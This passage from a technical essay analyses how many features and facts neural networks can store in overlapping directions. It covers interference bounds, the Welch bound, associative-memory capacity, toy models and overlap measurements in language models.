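To find such a row, Garg and colleagues apply Alon's theorem to every group of M/(4k+1) features. If d is below the bound, each group contains at least one interfering pair. They then treat the features as points and link every interfering pair. Since every group of this size contains a link, Turán's theorem, a classical result about networks, implies that there are at least 2kM links. Each link corresponds to at least one large entry in the table, so the M rows contain at least 2kM large entries in total, and some row has at least 2k.

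The result describes how the required width grows, but it can't be used to calculate the width a particular model needs, because the proof doesn't specify a constant factor. The result also requires M, the number of stored features, to be larger than 5k³/δ², which is 2.5 million with 50 active features (k) and a permitted error (δ) of 0.5.

### Searching for the active features

A decoder that isn't limited to fixed inner products can work with far less width. For example, if it detects that a hidden state contains three units of v, it can subtract 3v before reading u, which removes the interference from v. The difficult step is identifying which features are active.

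Basis pursuit, a method from the signal-processing field of compressed sensing, picks the combination of strengths with the smallest sum of absolute values among all those that would produce the observed hidden state. For suitable directions, this exactly recovers every combination of up to k active features with a width of order k log(M/k).

*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) explains why the answer can be unique even though M is larger than d. Suppose the directions have the restricted isometry property, which means that turning a list of strengths into a hidden state roughly preserves the list's length as a vector whenever at most 2k of the strengths are nonzero. If two different lists, each with k nonzero strengths, produced the same hidden state, their difference would have at most 2k nonzero strengths and produce the zero vector. That would shrink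 a nonzero length to zero, which the property rules out.

Random directions have this property with high probability at the stated width. For any one choice of 2k features, the chance that their directions badly distort some vector's length falls exponentially with d. The logarithm of the number of choices is of order k log(M/k), so a width of that order is enough for a union bound to cover them all. Basis pursuit needs a somewhat stricter version of the property than uniqueness does, but the required width is of the same order.

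Barin-Pacela and colleagues compare linear and nonlinear decoding for a million features with 100 active at once. They estimate that nonlinear recovery needs about 920 dimensions and linear recovery 20,000, with the common width of 4,096 in between. Both figures assume that the unknown constants in the formulas equal 1, so they indicate scale rather than real requirements. The linear figure is also doubtful because, with these values, the condition on Garg and colleagues' lower bound holds only for permitted errors above 2.2, which is more than the largest possible strength. The example illustrates the difference between k² and k, but it doesn't prove that linear reading fails at a width of 4,096.

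The guarantee for nonlinear decoding also assumes that the decoder knows the feature directions. In experiments on artificial data, Barin-Pacela and colleagues recovered the features almost perfectly when they supplied the true directions. Recovery was much worse with directions learned by sparse autoencoders, and a full search on those directions did not close the gap.

It is also unclear whether language models decode in this way. A single feed-forward layer takes inner products and applies a simple function to each one. Several layers in a row could refine their estimates step by step. Theoretical work shows that transformers, the type of network used in language models, can do this, but how much trained models do so is unknown.

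### Most inputs instead of every input

Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, keeps linear reading but asks for less. The set of active features is fixed first, and the directions are then drawn at random. For any one feature, the chance that the interference reaches δ is at most 2exp(−dδ²/2k). Adding up these chances over all M features shows that every reading is accurate, except with probability at most q, when

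$$d \ge \frac{2k}{\delta^2}\,\ln\frac{2M}{q}$$

The width now grows with k instead of k². For a million features, 50 of them active, about 7,600 dimensions are enough to keep the error within 0.5 with a failure probability of 1 percent. Guaranteeing success on every input took 553,000 dimensions. At a width of 4,096, this formula allows 26 active features, compared with four under the earlier one.

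The two results are compatible because Garg and colleagues require that no set of active features cause an error, while Vompa's bound allows some sets to. The bound implies that, averaged over random draws of the directions, at most 1 percent of sets cause an error. There are about 10²³⁵ ways to choose 50 active features from a million, so 1 percent is still about 10²³³ sets.

Extending Vompa's argument to every set at once shows where the extra factor of k comes from. The union bound then has to cover all the sets, and the logarithm of their number is of order k log(M/k). This replaces the logarithm in the formula and multiplies the k already there, so the required width is again of order k² log M.

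For ordinary text, Vompa's question seems closer to what matters, since a model can perform well without handling every combination of features. Vompa's simulations, with 40,000 trials per setting and up to 512 dimensions, closely matched the predicted failure rates when failures were rare. But they used random directions and picked the active features at random. In real text, certain features often occur together, and training may have placed their directions closer together or further apart than chance would. A model could therefore do better or worse on real text than the formula predicts.

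### How thresholds remove small interference

Often a later layer only needs to know whether a feature is present, and not its exact strength. Interference then does no harm as long as it doesn't push a reading across the threshold between "absent" and "present". Many neural networks have a built-in operation of this kind, the rectified linear unit or ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, write the reading as

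$$\hat z_j = \text{ReLU}(a_j \cdot h + \beta_j)$$

where β_j is a constant called the bias. With a bias of −0.3, any interference below 0.3 becomes zero. The drawback is that a genuine reading of 1 falls to 0.7.

A model with many stored features needs a larger bias. With 50 active features at a width of 4,096, an interference of 0.3 is 2.7 times the typical size. Random interference would still exceed 0.3 on about 0.33 percent of inactive features, giving about 3,300 false readings per million. A bias of −0.55 would reduce this to fewer than one false reading per million on average, but it would also cut the genuine reading to 0.45.

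The earlier example from Shi and colleagues, with two features stored in one dimension as +1 and −1, shows how much a ReLU can achieve. Let each feature be either 0 or 1 and be active independently with probability p. The hidden state is then h = z₁ − z₂, and the decoder estimates the two features as ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h). It fails only when both are active, with probability p², and then reports neither. The variance of each feature is p(1 − p), so the share of the variance left unexplained is

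$$\frac{p^2}{p(1-p)} = \frac{p}{1-p}$$

For p = 0.01 this is about 1 percent, and it approaches zero as the features become rarer.

No linear decoder is nearly as accurate. The best linear estimate of the first feature is p + h/2, which gives about 0.5 when only the first feature is active and about −0.5 when only the second is. It leaves exactly half of the variance unexplained, no matter how rare the features are. A researcher using a linear probe could easily conclude that the model stores neither feature well, even though a single ReLU per feature recovers both almost perfectly.

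The same thing works with three directions in a plane at angles of 120 degrees, where every overlap is −0.5. If only the first feature is active, the readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and the ReLU turns them into the correct values, 1, 0 and 0. If two features are active, each of them reads 0.5 instead of 1. If all three are active at equal strength, their directions add to zero, so no decoder can distinguish the result from an empty input.

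The width a layer needs also depends on where its threshold is set. Li and colleagues study a layer that has to decide, for every pair of features, whether both are active. Reading along the sum of the two directions gives about 0, 1 or 2, depending on how many of the pair are active. The best threshold is above the midpoint of 1.5, closer to 2, because pairs with one active member are so much more common than pairs with two that some will have unusually large errors. When M is enormous compared with k, moving the threshold reduces the width needed to get every pair right from 8k ln M to 2k ln M. The saving is smaller at realistic sizes. For a million features with 50 active, their full formulas give about 13,000 dimensions for the midpoint and 9,300 for the best threshold. Below these widths, a layer that reads random directions in this way is very likely to make at least one mistake.

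But thresholds do not remove the k² requirement for success on every input. Garg and colleagues prove that nearly the same width is necessary when features are either present or absent and each reading passes through a bias and an increasing function such as a ReLU. Such a function cannot reverse the order of two readings, so if interference makes a feature's reading higher on one input where the feature is absent than on another where it is present, no threshold can separate the two cases.

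### When overlap costs nothing

Two features that never occur together avoid the interference that arises when both are active. Their overlap still produces a false reading of the absent feature when the other is active. Whether this does harm depends on how the model reads the features.

Suppose the two features in the one-dimensional example are never active together. The ReLU decoder then makes no errors, even though the directions are exact opposites. The best linear decoder still leaves 49.5 percent of the variance unexplained at p = 0.01, hardly less than before. The overlap therefore causes no error if a threshold removes the false reading, or if the model never uses the reading of one feature in texts where the other appears. In the small networks of Elhage and colleagues, features tended to interfere when the presence of one made the other less likely.

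Overlap can even be useful between features that usually occur together. If two features always have the same strength z and are both stored in one dimension with the representation vector 1/√2, the hidden state is √2 z. Multiplying it by 1/√2 gives a reading of exactly z for each feature, half from the feature itself and half from interference. Prieto and colleagues found a similar effect in small networks trained to reconstruct which words appear in passages of Wikipedia, where "December" contributed to the reading of "Christmas".

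This kind of sharing saves space only as long as the usual pattern holds. If only one of the two features is active, both readings are 0.5, and the model cannot distinguish which one it was. Vompa gives "Christmas in July" as an example of an unusual combination that would require a model to keep such features separate.

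## Why overlap grows as more is stored

Pichat and colleagues claim that overlap increases with stored knowledge. This has to be tested separately for features in a hidden state and facts in a weight matrix, because an inactive feature adds nothing to a hidden state, while every fact in a weight matrix is present regardless of the question.

### More directions in a hidden state

In a space of width d, d directions can all be perpendicular, with no overlap between them. If one more is added and the others stay fixed, the squares of its overlaps with them add up to its squared length, which is 1. The largest overlap is smallest when all d are equal, and each is then 1/√d in absolute value, or 1/64 at a width of 4,096. If the old directions can move too, all 4,097 can be arranged so that every overlap is only 1/4,096 in absolute value.

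The Welch bound gives the smallest overlap that any arrangement of M directions could achieve. The engineer Lloyd Welch published it in 1974 while working on channels that carry several signals at once. Fickus and Mixon (2015), in *Tables of the existence of equiangular tight frames*, give a short proof. From the directions a₁, …, a_M, build the d-by-d table

$$F = a_1 a_1^{\top} + a_2 a_2^{\top} + \dots + a_M a_M^{\top}$$

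Multiplying out the squares shows that the squared entries of F add up to the sum of the squared overlaps of all M² ordered pairs, including each direction paired with itself. The d entries on the diagonal of F add up to M, because each direction contributes its squared length of 1. When d numbers add up to M, their squares add up to at least M²/d, so

$$\sum_{i,j} (a_i \cdot a_j)^2 \ge \frac{M^2}{d}$$

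Each direction paired with itself contributes 1. Removing these M terms leaves at least M(M−d)/d for the M(M−1) pairs of different directions. Dividing one by the other gives the smallest possible average squared overlap, and the largest squared overlap can't be below the average:

$$\max_{i \ne j} |a_i \cdot a_j| \ge \sqrt{\frac{M-d}{d(M-1)}}$$

Solved for M, this inequality gives the earlier limit of 6,936 directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions at a tolerance of 0.01. At that width, the largest overlap can be 0 up to M = 4,096, but it must be at least 0.011 at M = 8,192 and at least 0.015 at M = 40,960. Further increases in M barely raise this minimum, because the fraction (M−d)/(M−1) approaches 1 and the bound approaches 1/√d, or 0.0156, without exceeding it.

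The floor levels off because it comes from the average squared overlap between pairs. The total squared overlap grows roughly as M²/d and the number of pairs grows as M², so the average approaches 1/d. Random directions have the same average, so adding more directions never forces it above what chance would produce.

The sum of a direction's squared overlaps with all the others keeps growing as more directions are stored. The total that Shi and colleagues give implies that this sum is at least M/d − 1 on average, where M is the number of directions and d is the width. At a width of 4,096, this is 1 for 8,192 directions, 9 for 40,960 and 243 for a million. The whole sum would interfere with a reading only if every feature were active at once.

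Suppose instead that 50 randomly chosen features are active, each with a random strength of +1 or −1. In the most even arrangement, the typical error is 0.077 when the model stores 8,192 features and 0.104 when it stores 40,960. It stays below 0.11 no matter how many more features the model stores.

### When directions can reach the floor

A set of directions reaches the Welch bound only if every pair has the same overlap in absolute value and the directions cover the space evenly, meaning that F has M/d in each diagonal entry and zeros elsewhere. *Geometry of the Welch Bounds* (2009) explains that even coverage alone minimises the average squared overlap. Three directions 120 degrees apart in a plane meet both conditions, since every overlap is −0.5 and its absolute value equals the bound of 0.5.

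A set that meets both conditions can have at most d(d+1)/2 directions, because its tables a₁a₁ᵀ, a₂a₂ᵀ and so on are linearly independent and a symmetric d-by-d table has only that many free entries. At a width of 4,096, this limits M to 8,390,656. *Packings in real projective spaces* (Fickus, Jasper and Mixon, 2017) also gives a lower limit, which is 4,188 directions at this width, except in the case M = d + 1.

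Even within this range, few combinations of M and d allow a set of directions to reach the Welch bound exactly. Fickus and Mixon list the condition that 1 divided by the bound must be an odd integer unless M = 2d. For 40,960 directions in 4,096 dimensions, this value is about 67.5, so no arrangement reaches the bound. When M = 2d, d must be odd, which rules out 8,192 directions in 4,096 dimensions. For sets of the maximum size, d(d+1)/2, the only known examples beyond three dimensions are 28 directions in 7 dimensions and 276 in 23, according to *Existence and nonexistence of spherical 5-designs of minimal type* (2025).

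However, overlap slightly above the floor makes no practical difference. The 8,192 directions described earlier, which form two sets of 4,096 perpendicular directions, overlap by no more than 1/64. The construction extends to many more sets when the width d is a power of four, as 4,096 is. For such widths, *Real Mutually Unbiased Bases* (Boykin, Sitharam and colleagues, 2018) lists d/2 + 1 sets of d perpendicular directions, with overlaps of exactly 1/√d between directions from different sets.

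At a width of 4,096, that makes 2,049 sets and 8,392,704 directions in total. A model could in principle go from 8,192 features to more than eight million without increasing its largest overlap.

### Beyond eight million directions

Beyond this point, stronger bounds apply, which Jasper, King and Mixon (2019) collect in *Game of Sloanes*. Once M exceeds d(d+1)/2, some overlap must be at least 1/√d, so the arrangement of 8,392,704 directions is the best possible for its size. For larger sets, a bound by the mathematician Vladimir Levenshtein is higher:

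$$\max_{i \ne j} |a_i \cdot a_j| \ge \sqrt{\frac{3M - d(d+2)}{(M-d)(d+2)}}$$

At a width of 4,096, this gives 0.018 for ten million directions and 0.026 for a hundred million, and it levels off at 0.027.

The Welch bound misses this increase because it depends only on the average squared overlap, which can stay near 1/d while a few pairs overlap much more. Higher powers give those pairs more weight. Welch also proved a version for the power 2t, where t is any positive whole number:

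$$\max_{i \ne j} |a_i \cdot a_j|^{2t} \ge \frac{1}{M-1}\left(\frac{M}{\binom{d+t-1}{t}} - 1\right)$$

The same proof works because the t-th power of an inner product is itself an inner product in a larger space, whose dimension is the binomial coefficient in the formula. Setting t = 1 gives the original bound. With t = 10 and a width of 4,096, the floor approaches 0.033 only when M is far above 4 × 10²⁹.

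As the number of vectors M grows in a fixed number of dimensions d, some pair must eventually become almost parallel. *Two are better than one* (2011) gives a lower limit of 1 − 2M^(−1/(d−1)) on the largest overlap, which approaches 1 as M grows. At a width of 4,096, this limit is negative, and therefore uninformative, until M reaches 2⁴⁰⁹⁵, a number with 1,233 digits.

### Random directions

Training may never find such carefully balanced arrangements, so random directions are a useful comparison. Their typical overlap stays at 1/√d however many there are. The largest overlap rises because more pairs mean more chances of an unusual one. By the union bound from earlier, the chance that any overlap exceeds ε is below M² exp(−dε²/2). This expression equals 1 when

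$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{4 \ln M}{d}}$$

which is a good estimate of the largest overlap, though slightly too high.

| Directions M, at d = 4,096 | Lower limit on the largest overlap | Largest overlap among random directions |
|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 0 | about 0.09 |
| 8,192 | 0.011 | about 0.09 |
| 40,960 | 0.015 | about 0.10 |
| 4,096,000 | 0.0156 | about 0.12 |
| 100 million | 0.026 | about 0.13 |

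Increasing the number of directions a hundredfold from 40,960 therefore raises the largest random overlap only from 0.10 to 0.12. Doubling the overlap to 0.20 would take about 2.8 × 10¹⁸ directions, the fourth power of 40,960.

Width affects overlap much more than the number of features does. The largest Llama 3 model is four times as wide as the smallest and has about fifty times as many weights. Suppose it also stored fifty times as many features, or about two million instead of 40,960. The largest overlap between random directions would still fall from 0.10 to 0.06. If features were random directions, they would therefore be closer to orthogonal in larger models, unless the number of features grew far faster than the number of weights.

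For hidden states, the claim that overlap grows with knowledge is only weakly true. Some overlap is unavoidable once features outnumber dimensions, and the largest overlap can keep rising slowly as more features are added, but the typical overlap need not change. A large increase in interference would have to come from more features being active together, or from feature directions being spread less evenly than random ones.

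### More facts in one weight matrix

Recall the classical model of N facts in a weight matrix, W = v₁k₁ᵀ + … + v_N k_Nᵀ. With keys of length 1, multiplying W by the first key gives

$$W k_1 = v_1 + \sum_{i=2}^{N} (k_i \cdot k_1)\, v_i$$

The sum on the right is noise from the other facts. If the values are random directions, the terms of the sum are nearly perpendicular to each other, so their squared lengths add. With random keys, each squared overlap averages 1/d, and the length of the noise relative to the signal is about

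$$\sqrt{\frac{N-1}{d}}$$

At a width of 4,096, the noise reaches 0.1 near N = 41 stored facts and 1 near N = 4,097. The formula is the same as the one for interference between k active features, with N in place of k because a fact in the matrix can't be switched off. The noise keeps growing because each new fact adds another term to the sum, even though the typical overlap between two keys stays the same.

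Keys for related questions are unlikely to be random. Zahn, Beton and Chana (2026) point out in *Attention Is Not Retention* that "Paris is the capital of France" and "Lyon is a city in France" share words and contexts, so training tends to give them similar vectors. If the keys overlap by 0.5, each other fact adds 0.25 to the squared noise. Four other facts then make the noise as large as the signal, compared with 4,096 for random keys.

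Zahn and colleagues estimate that the noise grows in proportion to Nρ, where ρ is the average overlap between keys, but note that √N may be more accurate than N under some assumptions. The growth rate depends partly on the values. If all keys overlap by ρ and the values are random, the noise grows as ρ√N. If the values also share a common direction, their contributions add up along it and the noise grows as ρN.

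They also argue that no increase in model capacity can overcome this interference when keys overlap. They study memory that a model writes while in use, not knowledge from pre-training, but their conclusion is too strong even for that memory, because they assume that the model stores each fact by adding vkᵀ. Suppose five keys all overlap by 0.5. They are still linearly independent, so each key has a readout vector b whose inner product is 1 with that key and 0 with the other four, as in the "cat" and "happy" example. If the model stores vbᵀ instead of vkᵀ, it can retrieve every value exactly. This works for up to d linearly independent keys, although keys that are almost parallel need long readout vectors that are sensitive to noise.

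*Factual recall in linear associative memories* (Giorlandino, Goldt and Maillard, 2026) considers much larger numbers of facts. Keys drawn from a bell-curve distribution that varies more in some dimensions than in others overlap more than evenly spread keys do. But as long as the keys vary in every dimension, the best weight matrix can correct for the unevenness and store just as many facts.

### Choosing the best-matching answer

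Whether noise as large as the signal ruins a memory depends on what counts as recall. In John Hopfield's 1982 network, each stored item is a pattern of d entries, each +1 or −1, that serves as both key and value. Recall means reproducing the pattern entry by entry. Amit and colleagues showed in 1985 that the network can store about 0.14d patterns, or roughly 570 at d = 4,096. At that limit, the noise in each entry is about 0.37 times the signal, which flips about one entry in 270 at the first step. The network feeds its output back in as the next input, so these errors can create more.

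A language model has an easier job, because the returned vector only has to match the right value better than any other in a fixed list of answers. The score of answer j is the inner product of its value with the returned vector:

$$s_j = v_j \cdot W k_1$$

The right answer scores about 1. The noise vector has length about √(N/d) but is spread over d dimensions, so only about 1/√d of that length lies along each wrong value. A typical wrong score is therefore about (√N)/d in size.

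With 100,000 facts at a width of 4,096, the noise vector is about five times as long as the signal. Yet a typical wrong answer scores only about 0.08 above or below zero, and the highest wrong score is about 0.4, so the right answer still scores highest by a wide margin. Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024) note in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* that choosing from a fixed list in this way raises the capacity from order d to order d².

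Similar keys reduce this advantage for the plain sum. If all keys overlap by 0.5, every wrong answer starts with a score of about 0.5 instead of 0, because W k₁ contains half of every other stored value. The scores also fluctuate more, by about 0.5√(N/d). At a width of 4,096, mistakes then begin within a few hundred stored facts.

### How many facts fit

To estimate the limit for random keys, recall that the largest of N random draws is about √(2 ln N) times the typical size. The highest wrong score is therefore about √(2N ln N)/d, and it catches up with the right answer when

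$$d^2 = 2N \ln N$$

Barnfield and colleagues prove that this is the exact limit as N and d become large. Some weight matrix almost certainly retrieves all N facts if d² is a fixed percentage above 2N ln N, and almost certainly none does if d² is a fixed percentage below it. At a width of 4,096, the formula gives about 628,000 facts.

The plain sum of products vkᵀ can store only about 174,000 facts, because it needs d² to exceed 8N ln N. The right answer's score also fluctuates, and among so many questions, a few have both an unusually low score for the right answer and an unusually high score for a wrong one. Barnfield and colleagues fix this by storing all the facts in most of the dimensions, finding the facts whose right answers lead by too little, and using the remaining dimensions to correct only those facts.

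The proof that no matrix can do better expresses each requirement that a right answer outscore a wrong one as an inequality in the entries of W. Below the limit, multiplying these inequalities by suitable positive numbers and adding them cancels all the entries of W. If a matrix satisfied all the requirements, the sum would have to be both zero and greater than zero.

Giorlandino and colleagues reached the same limit by studying a simpler problem in which each question has its own list of wrong answers. They also describe how the plain sum spreads the right answers' scores widely, so some are higher than necessary and others too low. The best weights instead put all the right answers' scores just above the highest wrong scores.

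Restricting the rank of the matrix is equivalent to passing the key through a narrower middle layer. It lowers the limit on N ln N/d² from 0.50 to 0.46 at half the full rank and to 0.31 at a quarter. These lower figures are exact for the simpler problem, and the matrix can store at least as much in the original problem.

The formula underestimates capacity at realistic sizes. In simulations by Giorlandino and colleagues, networks stored more facts than it predicts. Barnfield and colleagues conjecture a correction that subtracts 3N ln ln N from the right-hand side, which would raise the predicted capacity for a width of 4,096 to about 860,000 facts.

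Every storage method has a limit of this general kind. Nichani and colleagues prove that recalling N independent facts, each with A equally likely answers, takes at least N log₂ A bits. When there are as many possible answers as facts, the best linear memory stores about 0.72 bits per weight at capacity.

If all the keys and values had to be exactly perpendicular, a linear memory could store only d facts, or 4,096 at this width, about 150 times fewer than the 628,000 above. The larger capacity requires a small overlap between each pair of keys.

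Feed-forward networks can store more because they have more weights. Nichani and colleagues construct one that multiplies each stored value by a power of the overlap between its key and the question's key. As in the network of Garcia and colleagues, taking a power shrinks small overlaps while the matching key keeps its full weight. With enough neurons to produce these powers, the number of facts the network can store grows in proportion to the number of weights, apart from logarithmic factors. In some settings in *Learning to Recall with Transformers Beyond Orthogonal Embeddings* (2026), a one-layer transformer reached this rate through ordinary gradient training, so the rate doesn't depend on a hand-built network.

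These results for linear memories assume that every question has a different answer. Many real questions share an answer, and Nichani and colleagues note that the capacity can then fall to the order of d. Suppose 4,096 stored questions have the answer "France". For a question about another country, the score for "France" is the sum of 4,096 random key overlaps of about 1/64 each. This sum is typically about 1 in absolute value, so "France" can score as high as the right answer.

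A memory filled past the limit still retains information about its facts. Barnfield and colleagues also study memories in which N is a fixed fraction of d², too many for every right answer to rank first. According to their formula, a matrix of width 4,096 could hold about two million facts and still rank almost every right answer in the top 1 percent. Later layers would then have to choose from about 20,000 candidates.

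Overlap grows with every fact added to a weight matrix if "overlap" means the total interference from other facts, but the overlap between individual keys need not change.

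## How close to perpendicular the directions in trained models are

To measure how close a network's features are to perpendicular, we have to know which directions represent them. Nobody has a complete list of those directions for any language model, so researchers began with small networks and artificial data, where they could choose the features themselves.

### Small networks with known features

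The toy model of Elhage and colleagues starts from a list x of M feature strengths. Each strength is zero with probability 1 − p and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into a hidden state h of width d, as the usual weighted sum of one vector a_j per feature, and then tries to recover each strength with a bias and a ReLU:

$$\hat x_j = \text{ReLU}(a_j \cdot h + \beta_j)$$

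Training adjusts the vectors a_j, whose lengths can vary here, and the biases β_j. It minimises the average of the loss

$$L = \sum_{j=1}^{M} I_j\,(x_j - \hat x_j)^2$$

where I_j is the importance of feature j. A vector with a length near 1 means that the network represents the feature, and a length near 0 means that it ignores it.

In one experiment, 20 features had to fit into five dimensions, and each feature was 30 percent less important than the one before. As in the smaller experiment described earlier, the network kept only the most important features, at right angles to each other, until the features became sparse. The less important features then began to overlap, and later the most important ones did too. Networks with 80 features and 20 dimensions behaved the same way.

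A case with two equally important features and one dimension shows why sparsity matters. The network can store one feature perfectly and guess the average for the other, which gives a loss of p/3 − p²/4. Or it can store the two features in opposite directions, as in the earlier example with +1 and −1, which gives a loss of p²/3. Opposite directions are better whenever p is below 4/7, and at p = 0.01 they reduce the loss about a hundredfold. Elhage and colleagues trained ten networks at each of many settings and found an abrupt switch between such arrangements, although the two losses are equal at the crossover point.

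To see which arrangements the networks learn when there is more room, they trained networks with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions. They measured how much of a dimension each feature has to itself:

$$D_j = \frac{\|a_j\|^2}{\sum_{i} (\hat a_j \cdot a_i)^2}$$

Here â_j is a_j scaled to length 1, and the sum includes feature j itself. A feature that is perpendicular to all the others has D = 1. The measured values clustered at a few fractions, most of which correspond to simple shapes:

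| Shape | Features and dimensions | D | Overlaps within the shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 4 in 3 | 3/4 | −0.33 |
| Triangle | 3 in 2 | 2/3 | −0.5 |
| Opposite pair | 2 in 1 | 1/2 | −1 |
| Pentagon | 5 in 2 | 2/5 | 0.31 and −0.81 |

Directions in different shapes were perpendicular, but some directions within the same shape overlapped substantially. The networks used superposition, then, without their directions being quasi-orthogonal at any small tolerance. Most of the large overlaps were negative, so the ReLU removed their effect when only one feature was active.

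The average overlap across all pairs can be low even when some directions are far from perpendicular. Suppose 60 features form 30 opposite pairs in 30 dimensions, with each pair perpendicular to the others. Each direction then has a squared overlap of 1 with its opposite and 0 with the other 58, for an average of 1/59. By the Welch bound, no other arrangement of 60 directions in 30 dimensions has a lower average.

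The shapes also depend on the features being equally common. With five features in two dimensions, the network learned a regular pentagon. When one feature became rarer, the others moved closer to it, until the pentagon collapsed into two opposite pairs and the network stopped representing the rare feature. Elhage and colleagues thought shapes this tidy were probably at least partly a peculiarity of the toy model.

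### How overlap and loss depend on width

Some words occur far more often than others. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) gave the features of the toy model unequal frequencies and studied how the loss falls as the network widens. Feature i was active with probability p_i, and its strength when active was a random number between 0 and 2. On average, one feature was active per input.

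Weight decay, a training setting that shrinks the weights a little at every step, controlled the amount of superposition. Large weight decay produced weak superposition, in which the network represents roughly the d most frequent features at right angles and ignores the rest. A version of negative weight decay that pulls every vector towards length 1 produced strong superposition, in which the network represents all M features with overlapping directions.

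In weak superposition, the loss comes from the ignored features. The squared strength of an active feature averages 4/3, so

$$L \approx \frac{4}{3} \sum_{i > d} p_i$$

The result depends on how quickly the frequencies p_i fall. If p_i is proportional to 1/i^α with α above 1, and M is much larger than d, the loss is proportional to 1/d^(α−1). For α = 1.2, doubling the width d reduces the loss by only 13 percent. The loss follows a power law only if the frequencies do.

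In strong superposition, the loss comes from overlap between feature directions. If the directions are well spread and M is much larger than d, a single active feature of strength 1 adds a squared error of about 1/d to the reading of every other feature. Liu and colleagues argue that the ReLU and the biases change the size of this error but not how it depends on d. Doubling the width should therefore halve the loss, almost regardless of how often each feature occurs.

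They tested this with 10,240 features and widths d from 8 to 1,024. Under strong superposition, the loss fell as 1/d to the power 1.01 ± 0.05 when the feature frequencies decreased exponentially, 1.0 ± 0.1 when they followed a power law and 0.89 ± 0.05 when they decreased linearly.

The networks separated some features better than others. In smaller networks with 1,000 features, about d²/2 of the more frequent ones had vectors longer than 1, and their mean squared overlap was close to the Welch bound. Rarer features had shorter vectors and larger overlaps. In some networks, the mean squared overlap among the rare features was close to 1 and hardly fell as the width increased. Many rare features can therefore be nearly parallel even when the average overlap across all features is low.

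### Token vectors in four model families

To apply this to language models, Liu and colleagues treated each token as a feature. The output layer contains one vector per token. These are readout vectors, because the inner product of each one with the final hidden state gives its token's score as the next token.

They examined four families of openly available models: OPT (125 million to 66 billion weights), GPT-2 (four sizes), Qwen2.5 (0.5 to 72 billion) and Pythia (70 million to 12 billion). In each model, they scaled the token vectors to length 1 and calculated the overlap between every pair. The mean squared overlap was roughly proportional to 1/d, but they did not fit a line because the measurements were so noisy.

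They also explain how such overlaps would affect the loss. Suppose the final hidden state has length 1 and points exactly along the right token's vector, and every token vector has length r. The right token's score is then r, and another token whose vector has an overlap of c_j with it gets r c_j. The usual training loss for language models is

$$L = \ln\Big(1 + \sum_j e^{\,r c_j - r}\Big)$$

For small overlaps, $e^{rc}$ is about 1 + rc + r²c²/2. The first of these terms doesn't depend on the overlaps. Positive and negative overlaps largely cancel in the second, and Liu and colleagues attribute what remains to language itself, since several tokens can often continue the same text. The third term contributes about

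$$\tfrac{1}{2}\, r^2 e^{-r} \sum_j c_j^2$$

and so falls as 1/d if r and the number of tokens stay the same. In the models they measured, the average length of the token vectors depended little on size.

Next, they measured the losses of all these models on four collections of text and fitted the formula

$$L = \frac{C}{d^{\,a}} + L_0$$

with a separate constant L₀ for each combination of model family and text collection. The exponent a was 0.91 ± 0.04. For Chinchilla, a family of models that DeepMind trained to study scaling, they combined two published relationships. The number of weights grows as d to the power 2.52, and the loss falls as the number of weights to the power 0.35, which gives an exponent of 0.88 ± 0.06 for the width. Both results are close to the predicted value of 1, but they describe loss and not overlap.

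The overlap measurements are direct evidence that larger models have more nearly orthogonal token vectors. If the squared overlap is proportional to 1/d, a model four times as wide has half the typical overlap. Pichat and colleagues' citations to Meta's reports do not provide such direct evidence.

However, models in the same family share a tokenizer, so the number of token vectors stays nearly constant as the width grows. We therefore can't infer from these measurements what happens when a larger model also stores more features. They also don't cover facts in weight matrices or weight changes from fine-tuning, so they don't show that tasks are better separated in larger models.

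The loss exponents are weaker evidence about geometry because the wider models are also deeper. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that part of the loss must come from the layers that process the text, and assume this part shrinks at a similar rate. They also expect width to explain less of the improvement beyond about 70 billion weights, where developers have mostly added layers.

### Comparison with random directions

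Random directions also have an average squared overlap of 1/d, so an output layer filled with random numbers would show the same trend. The trend alone therefore can't establish that training arranged the token vectors. To test that, we need to compare them with a null model, which is what we would see if training had not arranged them.

Liu and colleagues made such a comparison for their toy networks but report none for the four language model families. In most of the toy networks, the absolute overlaps between the well-represented features varied less than those between random directions, so training had spaced these features more evenly than chance would. The exceptions were mainly networks with very unequal feature frequencies.

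Borobia and colleagues compared directions from language models with random ones. They analysed 24 dictionaries from sparse autoencoders and 16 matrices through which the feed-forward layers of one model, LFM2.5-350M, write to the hidden state. For each direction a_i, they calculated a number called its leverage:

$$h_i = a_i^{\top} F^{-1} a_i, \qquad F = a_1 a_1^{\top} + \dots + a_M a_M^{\top}$$

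With the best possible readout vector, feature i receives a total squared interference of 1/h_i − 1 from the other features, where h_i is the feature's leverage. A feature that is perpendicular to all the others has a leverage of 1 and no interference. The leverages always add up to d, the number of dimensions, so with four times as many features as dimensions they average 1/4. If they are all equal, each feature's total squared interference is 3, and any inequality between them raises the average.

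Random directions came within 0.05 percent of the minimum interference. For the 40 sets of directions from language models, the average squared interference was between 1.0055 and 1.2018 times the minimum, so the typical interference was between 0.3 and 10 percent above it. Every set had a higher ratio than the same number of random directions of the same width, which means the learned directions were slightly worse than random ones for linear reading.

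Fitting an autoencoder could itself have caused this. To check, Borobia and colleagues used two collections of dictionaries that the research group EleutherAI had trained with the same method, one from the small language model SmolLM2-135M and the other from a copy of it with random weights. The ratio was between 1.0038 and 1.0065 for the random copy, and at least 1.0105 for the trained model in all ten layers they compared. This suggests that the extra unevenness comes from what the model learned, although the evidence is from only one pair of models.

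The ratio depended more on the layer than on the size of the dictionary. In Qwen3-8B, it was 1.2018 at layer 17 and 1.0178 at the last layer sampled. In Pythia-160m, it stayed between 1.067 and 1.075 while the dictionary grew from about 5 to 85 directions per dimension.

A ratio near 1 does not guarantee that the features are separate. If a set contains the same d perpendicular directions several times, all its leverages are equal and the ratio is exactly 1, yet no decoder can tell the copies apart. The ratio is also calculated with the best readout vectors, so it doesn't measure the overlaps between the directions themselves. In the earlier example, "cat" and "happy" had an overlap of 0.6 but no interference.

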